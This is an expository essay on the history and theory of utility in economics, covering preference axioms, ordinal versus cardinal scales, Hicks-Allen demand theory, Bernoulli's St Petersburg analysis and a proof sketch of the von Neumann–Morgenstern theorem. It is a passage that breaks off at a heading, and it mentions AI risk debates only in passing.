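# Ordinal, cardinal and revealed-preference utility in economics, and what AI risk arguments take from them

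## What a utility function is

In economics, a utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each option an agent might have, with higher numbers for the options the agent ranks higher. The agent may be a shopper, a firm, a gambler or a government. The function lets economists turn a question about choice into arithmetic, because an agent that takes its highest-ranked option takes the one with the largest number. Decision theorists and philosophers adopted the same tool, as did writers on the risks of advanced AI, some of whom argue that very capable systems will behave as maximizers of a utility function.

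For much of the nineteenth century, "utility" meant an amount of pleasure or satisfaction. Economists now use the word for at least three other kinds of number, which rest on different evidence and support different conclusions. All three start from the idea of a preference.

### Preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as an agent's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another. This differs from a judgment that something is good, which concerns only one thing, and from a claim that one thing is better than another regardless of what anyone thinks.

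In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, the economists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein (2023) make the idea of preference exact with an imaginary questionnaire. It has one question for every pair of options x and y, and the agent must give one of three answers: she prefers x to y, she prefers y to x, or she regards them as equally desirable. She can't say how much she prefers one option to another, so the model records the order of her options but not the intensity of her feelings. She also doesn't need to face a choice between the options to have a preference, just as people have preferences about the weather and about paintings in a museum they will never visit.

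An agent's preference relation specifies, for any two options, whether she ranks the first at least as high as the second. Economists write x ≽ y for "x ranks at least as high as y". She strictly prefers x to y if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and she is indifferent between them if both hold.

Economists usually impose two conditions on the record of an agent's preferences. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two options, with ties allowed. Transitivity requires that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C. Osborne and Rubinstein reserve the term "preference relation" for records that meet both conditions. Philosophers often use the term more loosely and state the conditions separately, which is more convenient when the conditions are in dispute.

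Suppose a parent ranks one outing at least as high as another only when every one of her children does, which Osborne and Rubinstein call the unanimity rule. If one child prefers the beach and another prefers the mountains, the parent has no ranking of the two, so her preferences are incomplete. This is different from indifference. If she were indifferent, a small improvement to one outing, such as an ice cream at the beach, would make her prefer it. But the second child still prefers the mountains, so the parent still has no ranking. A lack of preference that survives a small improvement is called a preferential gap.

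Preferences can be incomplete for several reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes an agent who has not yet worked out what she prefers from one who could settle the comparison in more than one way and one who cannot settle it at all. Its example of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

Transitivity fails under an equally ordinary rule. Someone comparing flats on rent, size and location might prefer whichever of two flats is better on at least two counts. Suppose three flats rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on size; and C, A, B on location. This person prefers A to B because of rent and location, B to C because of rent and size, and C to A because of size and location. The preferences form a cycle, although each comparison is sensible.

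People's indifference is not always transitive. In a well-known example, someone who dislikes sugar faces 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar, the next with one grain, and so on up to 999 grains. She cannot taste the difference one grain makes, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next. If her indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first. Many economists still regard transitivity as a requirement of rationality and attribute such cases to the limits of human perception.

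### Numbers that represent a ranking

A utility function u gives each option x a number u(x). It represents an agent's preference relation if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the agent ranks x at least as high as y, written x ≽ y. In Osborne and Rubinstein's example, an agent prefers a to b, is indifferent between b and c, and prefers c to d. Giving a, b, c and d the numbers 5, −1, −1 and −17 represents her preferences.

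When the options are finite in number, any complete and transitive ranking has such a function, and the proof amounts to a recipe. Find the options that the agent ranks lowest and give them the number 1. Set those aside, find the lowest of what remains, give them 2, and continue until nothing is left. In the example d gets 1, b and c get 2, and a gets 3. These numbers do the same job as 5, −1, −1 and −17, though they look nothing like them. (With infinitely many options the recipe can break down, and some rankings then have no utility function.)

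The two conditions are also necessary. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and if a is at least as large as b, and b at least as large as c, then a is at least as large as c. So no utility function in this sense can represent the parent with a preferential gap or the flat-hunter with circular preferences. A weaker representation can be given for the parent, but it only guarantees that x gets a higher number than y whenever she strictly prefers x to y. The beach must still get a higher number than the mountains, a lower one or the same one, although she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

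An agent with a utility function need not consult any numbers. Osborne and Rubinstein say explicitly that describing a person by a utility function means only that somebody could derive her preferences from it, not that she does so herself.

### What makes a number meaningful

The gap between 5 and −1 looks smaller than the gap between −1 and −17, which may be a fact about the agent or only a result of how the numbers were assigned. The general method for telling which comes from psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. Its members still disagreed in their final report in 1940, largely over what "measurement" meant. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed a way to resolve the dispute in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He counted any consistent rule for assigning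 numbers as some kind of measurement, and sorted the kinds by how the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

Stevens called a scale ordinal if its numbers convey only order, so any change that preserves the order is allowed. His own example was the hardness scale for minerals. Finishing places in a race are another. If we replace first, second and third with 10, 20 and 500, the list still shows who beat whom. The distances between the numbers mean nothing, because the runner in second place may have lost by a second or by an hour.

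Temperature allows fewer changes of scale. Converting Centigrade to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, which changes the size of the unit and the position of zero. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees become 50, 68 and 104. The second rise is twice the first on both scales (20 degrees against 10, then 36 against 18), so comparisons of differences don't depend on which scale is used. Ratios of readings do, since 40 is twice 20 but 104 is not twice 68, so it makes no sense to call one day twice as hot as another. Stevens called this kind of scale an interval scale.

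Length is measured on a ratio scale, which means that we can choose the unit but not the zero point. A six-foot plank is twice as long as a three-foot plank, whether we measure them in feet or inches.

Economists call utility ordinal if only the order of its numbers is meaningful, as with finishing places in a race. They call it cardinal if ratios of differences are also meaningful, as with temperatures in Celsius, where the zero and unit are arbitrary. ("Cardinal" also covers ratio scales, but in modern utility theory it nearly always means interval scales.) The utility function from the questionnaire is ordinal. The agent reported only an order, and the recipe for constructing the numbers used only that order, so the large gap between −1 and −17 is arbitrary.

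### Utility as felt satisfaction

Older writers meant something more substantial by "utility". For the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, it was a property of objects, their tendency to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he wrote that an object or action serves a person's interest when it adds to the sum total of that person's pleasures or reduces the sum total of their pains. In an 1822 note, he complained that the word "utility" is not as clearly connected to pleasure and pain as "happiness" is.

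William Stanley Jevons brought this idea into mathematical economics in the 1870s. He was one of the marginalists, economists who explained prices by the satisfaction people get from one more unit of a good. Jevons treated a feeling as a quantity with two dimensions, intensity and duration. On a graph of intensity over time, the amount of pleasure is the area under the curve. He counted pain as negative pleasure and held that people act to make the balance as large as they can.

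He knew he had no unit for the area, and admitted that a unit of pleasure is difficult even to conceive. But he argued that physicists cannot observe gravity directly either and measure it by its effect on a pendulum, so economists could likewise estimate feelings from their effects on buying, selling and working. He also thought his theory needed very little measurement. It depended on the point at which a buyer has had enough, when a little more of the good would give her the same pleasure as the money it costs. To find that point, she only has to judge whether two small amounts of pleasure are equal.

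The historian of economics Ivan Moscati argues in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?* (2011) that Jevons and his fellow marginalists Carl Menger and Léon Walras were not cardinalists in the present sense, although histories of economics usually describe them as cardinalists whom the next generation of ordinalists overthrew. According to Moscati, all three understood measurement as nearly everyone did between 1870 and 1910, as finding how many times a thing contains a unit. They therefore wanted to measure utility much as we measure length, which requires more than cardinal utility does today, when it is enough to compare differences. Moscati also finds that this view of measurement fitted badly with their economic work, as the example of Jevons suggests.

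*Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, Lenfant's review of Moscati's later book on the subject, contests the thesis that the marginalists were not cardinalists. Lenfant thinks Moscati puts too much weight on ideas about measurement, and too little on what each writer meant by utility and how economists' views of rationality changed. Whoever is right about the labels, if pleasure could be counted in units, we could make claims that an ordinary cardinal scale does not support, such as that one meal gave twice the satisfaction of another.

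On the old view, a person prefers x to y because x gives her more utility. Early in the twentieth century, economists began to reverse this explanation, treating the preference as basic and utility as a "numerical index" of the ranking, as Moscati puts it in *Measuring Utility*. On this newer view, if a modern text contains the sentence "she prefers x because it has higher utility", the second half of the sentence only restates the first.

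### Lotteries and expected value

So far, every option has had an outcome that is certain. Most real options don't, and economists model them as lotteries, which are options that yield stated outcomes with stated probabilities. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is an operation that succeeds nine times in ten.

The simplest way to value a lottery over money is by its expected value, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* retells an example that the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens gave in 1657. One player hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and a second player picks a hand and keeps what is in it. The expected value is ½ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 5 shillings, and Huygens held that the game is worth exactly that to the second player.

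Expected utility replaces payoffs with utility numbers, because many outcomes are not sums of money and the same sum may matter more to one person than to another. Moscati illustrates this with a raffle with 10,000 tickets at five euros each, where the winner gets a holiday in Greece and her five euros back. If the holiday has a utility of 60,000 and losing five euros has a utility of −7, the expected utility of a ticket is 60,000 × 1/10,000 − 7 × 9,999/10,000, or about −1. If staying out of the raffle has a utility of 0, it is the better choice under expected utility theory.

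If the number for the holiday is raised to 80,000 and the others are left alone, the holiday still ranks first, keeping the five euros second, and losing them last. But the ticket's expected utility is now about +1, so the advice is to buy. A change that preserves the order made no difference when all the options were certain, but here it reverses the decision. Changing only the zero and unit of the scale cannot do this. If all the original numbers are doubled and then increased by 100, the ticket comes to about 98, against 100 for staying out, so the advice is still not to buy. An agent who wants to average utilities therefore needs numbers on an interval scale, which her ranking of sure outcomes cannot supply. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to obtain such numbers from her ranking of lotteries.

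### Three notions of utility

Ordinal utility assigns numbers to an agent's options to record how she ranks them, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. Von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher probability-weighted average. These numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Revealed-preference utility summarizes observed choices by giving whatever the agent chose a number at least as high as that of anything else she could have had.

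These notions differ in the data that determine the numbers. An ordinal function requires a full ranking, which may include comparisons the agent will never have to act on. A vNM function requires a ranking of lotteries, including many she has never been offered. A revealed-preference function requires only a record of what she picked and what else was available, but a short record doesn't determine most of her ranking, so many different functions will fit it.

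Ordinal utilities, by definition, carry no information beyond their order, and the same is usually true of utilities inferred from a record of purchases. With vNM utility, the ratios of differences are also meaningful because they determine which gambles the agent will accept. This does not imply that they measure how strongly she wants each outcome. Economists have argued about whether they do since the 1940s, and Moscati lists this among the questions on which they have reached no consensus.

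Another question is whether utility functions correspond to something in a decision maker's mind or are useful fictions that yield correct predictions. Osborne and Rubinstein take preferences to be mental attitudes that exist apart from any choice. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choice alone, without reference to mental states, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, most economists have not gone that far. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. An economist can accept that choices between lotteries fix a cardinal scale and still hold that the scale describes only a pattern in behaviour.

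## Utility as a ranking of options

Ordinal utility came out of the theory of demand, which explains how much of each good people buy as prices and incomes change. Economists after Jevons and the other marginalists found that to explain purchases, they needed to know how a buyer ranks the bundles of goods she might buy, but not how much satisfaction each bundle gives her.

### Demand without amounts of satisfaction

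The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto made this discovery around 1900 using the indifference curve, which he took from Francis Edgeworth. On a graph whose axes show the amounts of two goods, an indifference curve joins all the bundles that a buyer ranks equally. If utility is the height of a hill, these curves are its contour lines.

The British economist John Hicks sets out Pareto's argument in *Value and Capital* (1939). A straight line represents all the bundles that cost exactly the buyer's income. Wherever the line crosses an indifference curve, she can reach a higher curve by moving along the line. She stops where the line only touches a curve, because a move in either direction would take her to a lower one. To find that point, an economist has to know which curves are higher, but not how much higher, so the theory can predict the same purchases without amounts of utility.

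In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (1934), Hicks and R. G. D. Allen observed that we can number successive indifference curves 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and the buyer's choices give no reason to prefer either series.

Pareto never rebuilt his own theory on this basis and kept using concepts that made sense only if utility was a quantity. The Russian economist Eugen Slutsky did much of the rebuilding in a highly mathematical article, published in an Italian journal in 1915, but the article had little influence for years. Hicks saw it only when his own work was far advanced, and then described his own theory as essentially Slutsky's.

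### A worked example

Suppose a buyer ranks bundles of x kilos of rice and y kilos of beans by the product xy. The table shows the values of three bundles under this function and two others, the natural logarithm of xy and −1/(xy). Both rise whenever xy rises, so all three functions represent the same ranking.

| | xy | ln(xy) | −1/(xy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilo of rice, 4 of beans | 4 | 1.39 | −0.25 |
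| 3 of rice, 3 of beans | 9 | 2.20 | −0.11 |
| 5 of rice, 4 of beans | 20 | 3.00 | −0.05 |
| Marginal utility of rice as she gets more rice | constant | falls | falls |
| Marginal utility of rice as she gets more beans | rises | constant | falls |
| Beans needed to make up for a little less rice | y/x | y/x | y/x |

The bundles are in the same order in every column, but the sizes of the steps between them differ. Under xy, the step from the first bundle to the second is 5 and the step from the second to the third is 11. Under the logarithm, the steps are 0.81 and 0.80, so the first step is now the larger one.

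Diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before, also depends on which function we use. If the buyer has four kilos of beans, then under xy every extra kilo of rice adds 4, however much rice she already has. Under the logarithm, her second kilo of rice adds 0.69 and her third adds 0.41. She makes the same choices under both functions, so we can't use her behaviour to determine which is right.

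The last row of the table shows the marginal rate of substitution, which Hicks and Allen used in place of marginal utility. It is the amount of one good that would exactly compensate a person for losing a small amount of another. With one kilo of rice and four of beans, this buyer needs about four grams of beans for each gram of rice she gives up. With three kilos of each, she needs one gram. The rate equals the ratio of the two marginal utilities, which is y to x under the first function and 1/x to 1/y under the second, or y/x in both cases. In general, an order-preserving change multiplies both marginal utilities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

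At the buyer's best affordable bundle, this rate equals the ratio of the prices. If rice costs 2 a kilo, beans cost 3, and she has 24 to spend, she buys six kilos of rice and four of beans, since 4/6 = 2/3. If rice goes up to 3, she buys four kilos of each. All three functions give these answers.

Hicks also had to replace diminishing marginal utility, and he chose a diminishing marginal rate of substitution. This buyer is indifferent between two kilos of rice with six of beans, three with four, and four with three. She will give up two kilos of beans for her third kilo of rice, but only one for her fourth. Hicks stressed that this was a new assumption, not the old one renamed. With the utility function xy, for example, the marginal utility of rice never diminishes, but the rate of substitution does. He made the assumption because buyers do settle on particular bundles. If the rate increased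 as she bought more rice, the point where her budget line touched an indifference curve would be worse than the points near it on the line, and she would move away from it.

Edgeworth and Pareto's test for complementary goods did not survive. Under it, two goods are complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if more of one lowers it. Hicks and Allen objected that the answer usually depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If x and y are the amounts of rice and beans, the two goods are complementary under the utility function xy, unrelated under its logarithm and competitive under −1/(xy), although all three functions rank the buyer's options identically. In Hicks and Allen's own definition, which uses a third good, beans are complementary with rice against potatoes if a shift towards rice leads the buyer to choose more beans and fewer potatoes.

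The ordinal theory can also explain why people sometimes buy less of a good when its price falls. Hicks and Allen split the effect of a price cut into two parts, which economists can work out from indifference curves: the buyer is in effect richer, and the good is cheaper relative to others. The change in relative price always increases purchases of the good, but being richer can reduce them, because people buy less of some goods as they grow richer. A poor household may buy less bread when bread gets cheaper if it spends much of its income on bread, would buy less bread with more money, and has few close substitutes for it. Marshall had discussed such a case, and the ordinal theory gives the conditions for it without referring to satisfaction.

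Hicks argued from Occam's razor that economists do better without a quantity of utility, since they do not need one to explain markets. The 1934 article had gone further and credited Pareto with demonstrating that utility is immeasurable. The argument shows only that utility cannot be measured from choices among bundles that the buyer is certain to get. In the book Hicks was more careful, and allowed that his argument did not rule out a measure of satisfaction for anyone with other grounds for believing in one.

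### When a ranking has a utility function

Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options has a utility function, because we can number the options from the bottom up. Osborne and Rubinstein do this for a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A filmgoer wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible, near the exit. The worst seat, at the right-hand end of the front row, gets the number 1, and the best, at the left-hand end of the back row, gets 2,000. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

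A lexicographic ranking can lack a utility function if the options vary continuously. Suppose each option is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and an agent prefers the pair with the larger first number, using the second number only to break ties. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function represents this ranking.

1. Suppose there is such a function u. For any first number a, the agent prefers (a, 1) to (a, 0), so there is a gap between u(a, 0) and u(a, 1).
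2. If a is larger than b, she prefers even (a, 0) to (b, 1). The gap for a therefore lies wholly above the gap for b, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, so we can match each number between 0 and 1 with a fraction of its own.
4. Georg Cantor proved that there are too many numbers between 0 and 1 for such a matching, so u cannot exist.

This agent also has no indifference curves. No amount of the second good makes up for any loss of the first, so she has no marginal rate of substitution. Hicks and Allen assumed that some amount would always compensate.

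Debreu avoided this problem by assuming that preferences are continuous. If a sequence of bundles approaches some limit and the agent ranks every bundle in it at least as high as z, continuity requires her to rank the limit at least as high as z too, and likewise for "at most as high". The lexicographic agent violates this. She prefers (0.6, 0), (0.51, 0), (0.501, 0) and so on to (0.5, 1), but the sequence approaches (0.5, 0), which she ranks below (0.5, 1). Debreu's theorem, as Barten and Böhm (1982) state it in their handbook chapter *Consumer Theory*, is that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking has a continuous utility function, meaning one without jumps. The theorem also requires a mild technical condition on the set of options, which bundles of finitely many goods always meet. Some rankings that violate continuity still have utility functions, but those functions have jumps.

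Another way to represent a lexicographic agent's preferences is to give each option a list of numbers instead of a single number. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, proved that such lists, compared entry by entry as words are in a dictionary, can represent an ordering of any set of alternatives. A lexicographic agent's preferences are therefore orderly, even though assigning a single number to each option can't represent them.

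### Completeness and the small-improvement test

Assigning a number to each option cannot fully represent an agent's preferences if they are incomplete, meaning that the agent neither ranks some pairs of options nor considers them equally good. A person can still pick an option from such a pair, so making a choice does not show that preferences are complete, although economists often treat completeness as a formality because a person who must choose will choose something.

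As with the parent's choice of outing, a small improvement to one option shows whether such a person is indifferent or has a preferential gap. Suppose someone is offered a Fabergé egg or her own long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. She prefers the egg with a dollar added to the egg alone. If she still does not prefer the egg and dollar to the album, she has a preferential gap.

No utility function fits these attitudes, because it would have to give the egg and the album the same number, and give the egg with the dollar a number higher than the egg's but no higher than the album's.

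Many philosophers regard this as the best argument that rational preferences can be incomplete. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that it assumes transitivity. If we assume completeness instead, the woman must be indifferent between the egg and the album, and her preferences violate transitivity because the extra dollar does not make her prefer one to the other. He concludes that the case alone gives no reason to give up one condition rather than the other. He is right, but a utility function requires both conditions, so none can represent her preferences either way.

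Anyone who wants to keep both conditions must deny that a rational person could have these attitudes. Raleigh cites the philosopher Donald Regan, who held that such a person should regard herself as uncertain how the options compare. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) rejects this view and two others, that such options cannot be compared and that "better" is too vague to settle the matter. She argues for a fourth relation, parity, which can hold between two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. If she is right, standard utility functions cannot describe every attitude a rational person may have. Regan's view seems more convincing for value than for preference. There may be an unknown fact about which of two careers is better, but it is harder to see what would make it true that a person prefers one of them if no offer reveals the preference.

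Completeness is also a demanding condition for ordinary shoppers. Barten and Böhm say the assumption can be tested empirically, and mention the complaint that consumers needn't rank every possible bundle when they will only ever choose among a few. They add that economists have derived consistent demand from weaker conditions, so demand theory can relax completeness, although an exact utility function still requires it.

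Assuming continuity may also commit an economist to completeness. Barten and Böhm give a theorem that David Schmeidler proved in 1971 about transitive preferences over a set of options that is all in one piece, such as all bundles of divisible goods. If the agent strictly prefers at least one option to another, and her preferences are continuous in a slightly stronger sense than Debreu's, they must be complete. The stronger sense requires that a strict preference survive any small enough change in either option. Someone who ranks one bundle above another only if it has at least as much of every good and more of some does not meet this requirement. She prefers two kilos of rice and one of beans to one kilo of each, but loses that preference if a single bean is removed from the first bundle. An economist who assumes this kind of continuity for mathematical convenience therefore also rules out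 preferential gaps.

Some writers defend completeness differently, arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences could make a series of trades that leaves it with an outcome worse than one it had turned down. This argument is most prominent in the debate over whether advanced AI will maximize expected utility.

### Three claims within ordinalism

Economists often explain the ordinal character of utility by saying that utility merely represents preferences. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, argue that this explanation leaves out a step. They divide ordinalism into three claims:

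1. Utility functions only represent preferences.
2. Preferences are only dispositions to put options in order.
3. Choices only inform an observer about that order.

The first claim rules out the older view that utility is a feeling of satisfaction, but it does not make utility ordinal, because a representation must preserve whatever the preferences contain. Suppose the buyer of rice and beans ranks her three bundles and also says that she prefers the third to the second by more than she prefers the second to the first. The function xy still represents her preferences, with steps of 5 and 11, but its logarithm does not, because the second step is smaller than the first. Utility is still only a representation of her preferences, but some order-preserving changes to the numbers are no longer allowed. With enough comparisons of this kind, the numbers become cardinal.

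Only the second claim, therefore, excludes cardinal utility, and ordinalists seldom argued for it. Hicks wrote that economists must start from the indifference map and allow nothing more. He meant to restrict the concept of utility, but Baccelli and Mongin observe that he also restricted the concept of preference. They find it unclear whether Pareto and his followers saw this restriction as part of what "preference" means or as a technical decision made for the theory. If it was a technical decision, its success in demand theory justifies it there but does not rule out other uses of utility.

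The third claim follows from the second, since choices cannot reveal more than preferences contain. But an economist can reject the second and keep the third. Allen took the third for granted in 1935, when he wrote that choices could not show how much more a person prefers one thing to another, and that only introspection or questioning could support such comparisons.

### What a ranking cannot support

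A ranking cannot support claims about intensity of preference. Hicks saw no sense in saying that a consumer desires one collection of goods five per cent more than another. In the worked example, the ranking does not even determine which step is larger.

A ranking also cannot support averages, as the raffle for a holiday in Greece showed. The same problem arises if the buyer can either have her second bundle for certain or toss a coin for one of the other two. The coin toss averages 12 under xy, more than the second bundle's 9, but its average under the logarithm is 2.19, slightly less than the second bundle's 2.20. Hicks and Allen expected the theory of risk to be one of the main beneficiaries of the ordinal approach, but that theory needs more than a ranking of certain outcomes.

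Adding ordinal utilities across people also fails. Suppose Ana gives a quiet flat 3 and a central flat 1, while Ben gives them 1 and 2. The totals are 4 for the quiet flat and 3 for the central one. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten keeps his ranking the same but changes the totals to 13 and 21, so the central flat now has the higher total. Cardinal utilities have the same problem unless something fixes a common unit for both people, because multiplying by ten only changes the unit. Rankings are enough when everyone prefers the same flat, since its total is then higher whatever numbers we use to represent them.

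Edgeworth wanted to keep the assumption that utility is measurable because he valued the theories of public finance and industrial conciliation that relied on it. Hicks and Allen replied that economists could build more general theories without the assumption and recover the traditional ones as a special case by adding an explicit ethical postulate.

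## Utility as a scale measured with lotteries

We can't average utilities that record only a ranking, but the idea of averaging utility is much older than the ordinal theory. Eighteenth-century mathematicians introduced it to explain why nobody would pay much to play a certain coin game.

### The St Petersburg game

Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and then pays Paul. Paul gets one ducat if heads comes up on the first throw, two if it first comes up on the second, four if on the third, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. The chances of these results are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the expected value of the game is

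½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

This sum is infinite. If Paul went by expected value, he would not sell his place in the game for any amount of money, but most people would gladly sell it for 20 ducats.

The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli devised a version of the game with a die in 1713, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728. Moscati recounts that they explained the low price differently. Nicolaus thought people treat very unlikely events as impossible, so they ignore the enormous prizes that follow a long run of tails. Cramer thought people value money by the use they can make of it, so 100 million gives them more satisfaction than 10 million, but not ten times as much.

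Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli reached Cramer's idea independently, and the academy in St Petersburg published his paper in 1738. The paper, translated into English in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, begins with a very poor man who holds a ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing, which gives it an expected value of 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be unwise to refuse to buy it at that price. He concluded that a gamble's value to a person depends on the utility of the prizes to that person.

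He assumed that a small gain adds utility in proportion to the gain and in inverse proportion to the person's wealth. A small gain dx therefore adds b·dx/x to the utility of someone with wealth x, where b is a constant. Adding up these increments gives a logarithmic utility function, u(x) = b log x. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of utility, whether from 100 ducats to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

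Bernoulli valued a gamble by averaging the utilities of the fortunes the person might end up with, then finding the sure sum of money that would be just as good. By this method, the coin game is worth two ducats to a person who owns nothing, about three to someone with ten ducats, about four to someone with 100, and about six to someone with 1,000.

The theory also explained how an insurance contract can benefit both parties. In Bernoulli's example, a merchant can sell a cargo for 10,000 rubles if it arrives, but five ships in a hundred sink on the route. The expected loss is 500 rubles, and the insurer charges 800. By expected value, the merchant should never pay this. By Bernoulli's method, he should pay it if he owns less than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, and the insurer should accept the risk if he owns more than about 14,243.

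Bernoulli's explanation starts with utility. Each sum of money gives people a certain amount of it, and they turn down some gambles because they judge them by their average utility. But he could not check that the logarithm was the right function. Cramer had suggested the square root, which ranks sums of money in the same order but makes the game worth about 2.9 ducats, instead of two, to someone who owns nothing. The logarithm also fails to solve the puzzle in general, because average utility becomes infinite again if the prizes grow fast enough.

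Bernoulli also gave no reason why people should average utilities. A casino that plays thousands of times can expect results close to the average, but Paul plays only once.

### Preferences first

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern reversed Bernoulli's order by starting with an agent's preferences between lotteries. They proved that, if these preferences meet certain conditions, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average. The proof does not assume that the agent averages anything. Mongin (1997) writes in *Expected Utility Theory* that economists had made few explicit calculations of expected utility before 1944, and that the theorem took its modern form only in the early 1950s, in the work of Jacob Marschak and of Israel Herstein and John Milnor.

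The usual statement has four axioms. Here L, M and N are any lotteries, including those that yield one outcome for certain. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N gives the agent L with probability p and N otherwise. L ≻ M means the agent strictly prefers L to M.

1. Completeness: the agent ranks any two lotteries. Either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture is worse. That is, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N.
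4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Completeness is more demanding here than in the theory of demand, because the agent has to rank every lottery over the outcomes. Suppose someone prefers a dinner to a 30% chance of a holiday, and prefers a 50% chance of the holiday to the dinner, but has no preference between the dinner and any chance in between. This preferential gap covers a range of probabilities, so a single number can't represent how she values the dinner relative to the holiday.

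Continuity can seem unreasonable when one of the outcomes is terrible. Most people prefer ten pounds to one pound, and one pound to death. The axiom requires them to give up a sure pound for a gamble between ten pounds and death if the chance of death is small enough. Some would refuse, although many accept similar gambles when they cross a busy road to save a little money. Someone who would refuse however small the chance of death ranks outcomes lexicographically, with survival first, so a single utility number for each outcome cannot represent her preferences.

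Suppose the agent prefers the dinner to a ticket with a 30% chance of the holiday. Now suppose she must choose between them before a coin toss, and she gets her choice if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Independence requires her to choose the dinner, as she would without the coin.

A similar axiom for bundles of goods would be absurd. A person may prefer a scarf to a left shoe, but prefer the left shoe if she is also getting the right one. The goods in a bundle can complement each other because she gets all of them, whereas a lottery gives her only one of its outcomes. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace this argument to von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that the alternatives in a lottery are mutually exclusive.

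The notation also builds in the assumption that a 50% chance of a ticket with a 30% chance of the holiday is equivalent to a 15% chance of the holiday. Someone who enjoys suspense might prefer the two draws. Mongin reports that decision theorists now blame this assumption for some of the cases in which people's choices depart from expected utility.

### Why the axioms lead to an average

The proof is easiest when there are finitely many outcomes. Let B be the best and W the worst, and suppose the agent strictly prefers B to W. We match each lottery with a gamble whose only outcomes are B and W, then compare the gambles' chances of B.

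1. The agent prefers a higher chance of B. Compare a 70% chance of B with a 50% chance, with W as the only other outcome. Both gambles can give B in the same 50% of cases and W in the same 30%. They differ only in the remaining 20%, where the 70% gamble gives B and the 50% gamble gives W. Independence lets us ignore the cases in which they agree, so she prefers the 70% chance. The same reasoning works for any two probabilities.
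2. Each outcome matches some chance of B. Take an outcome x that she ranks between B and W. By continuity, she prefers the gamble to x if the chance of B is high enough, and x to the gamble if it is low enough. By step 1, she switches only once as the chance rises. At the switching point she must be indifferent, because continuity implies that a strict preference would survive a small change in the chance. Call this chance u(x), and let u(B) = 1 and u(W) = 0.
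3. We can replace every outcome with its match. Suppose a lottery yields x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on. By independence, she is indifferent if we replace x₁ with a gamble that gives B with probability u(x₁) and W otherwise, and do the same for the other outcomes. The lottery now always ends in B or W, and its total chance of B is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … .
4. She prefers the lottery with the higher total chance of B. This follows from step 1 and transitivity. The total is also the probability-weighted average of the utilities, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

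On this scale, the expected utility of a lottery is a probability. The agent regards the lottery as exactly as good as a gamble that gives her the best outcome with that probability and otherwise the worst. Bernoulli had to assume that people value a gamble by its average utility. Here the average follows from the ordinary rule for combining probabilities, and it applies even to a gamble the agent will take only once.

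All these utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no lottery over the outcomes can have infinite expected utility. This version of the theorem does not cover the St Petersburg game, because the game has no largest prize. Extending the theorem to such games requires further conditions.

Conversely, if an agent ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function, her preferences satisfy all four axioms. For example, mixing two lotteries with the same third one multiplies the difference between their averages by a positive number, so it cannot change their order.

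We can also prove that the scale is unique except for its zero and unit. Suppose another function, v, also ranks the agent's lotteries by its average. She is indifferent between x and the gamble that gives B with probability u(x), so the two must have the same average under v:

v(x) = u(x)v(B) + (1 − u(x))v(W) = v(W) + [v(B) − v(W)]u(x).

To get from u to v, we therefore multiply by a positive number, v(B) − v(W), and add v(W), as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. This makes vNM utility cardinal.

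### A dinner and a holiday

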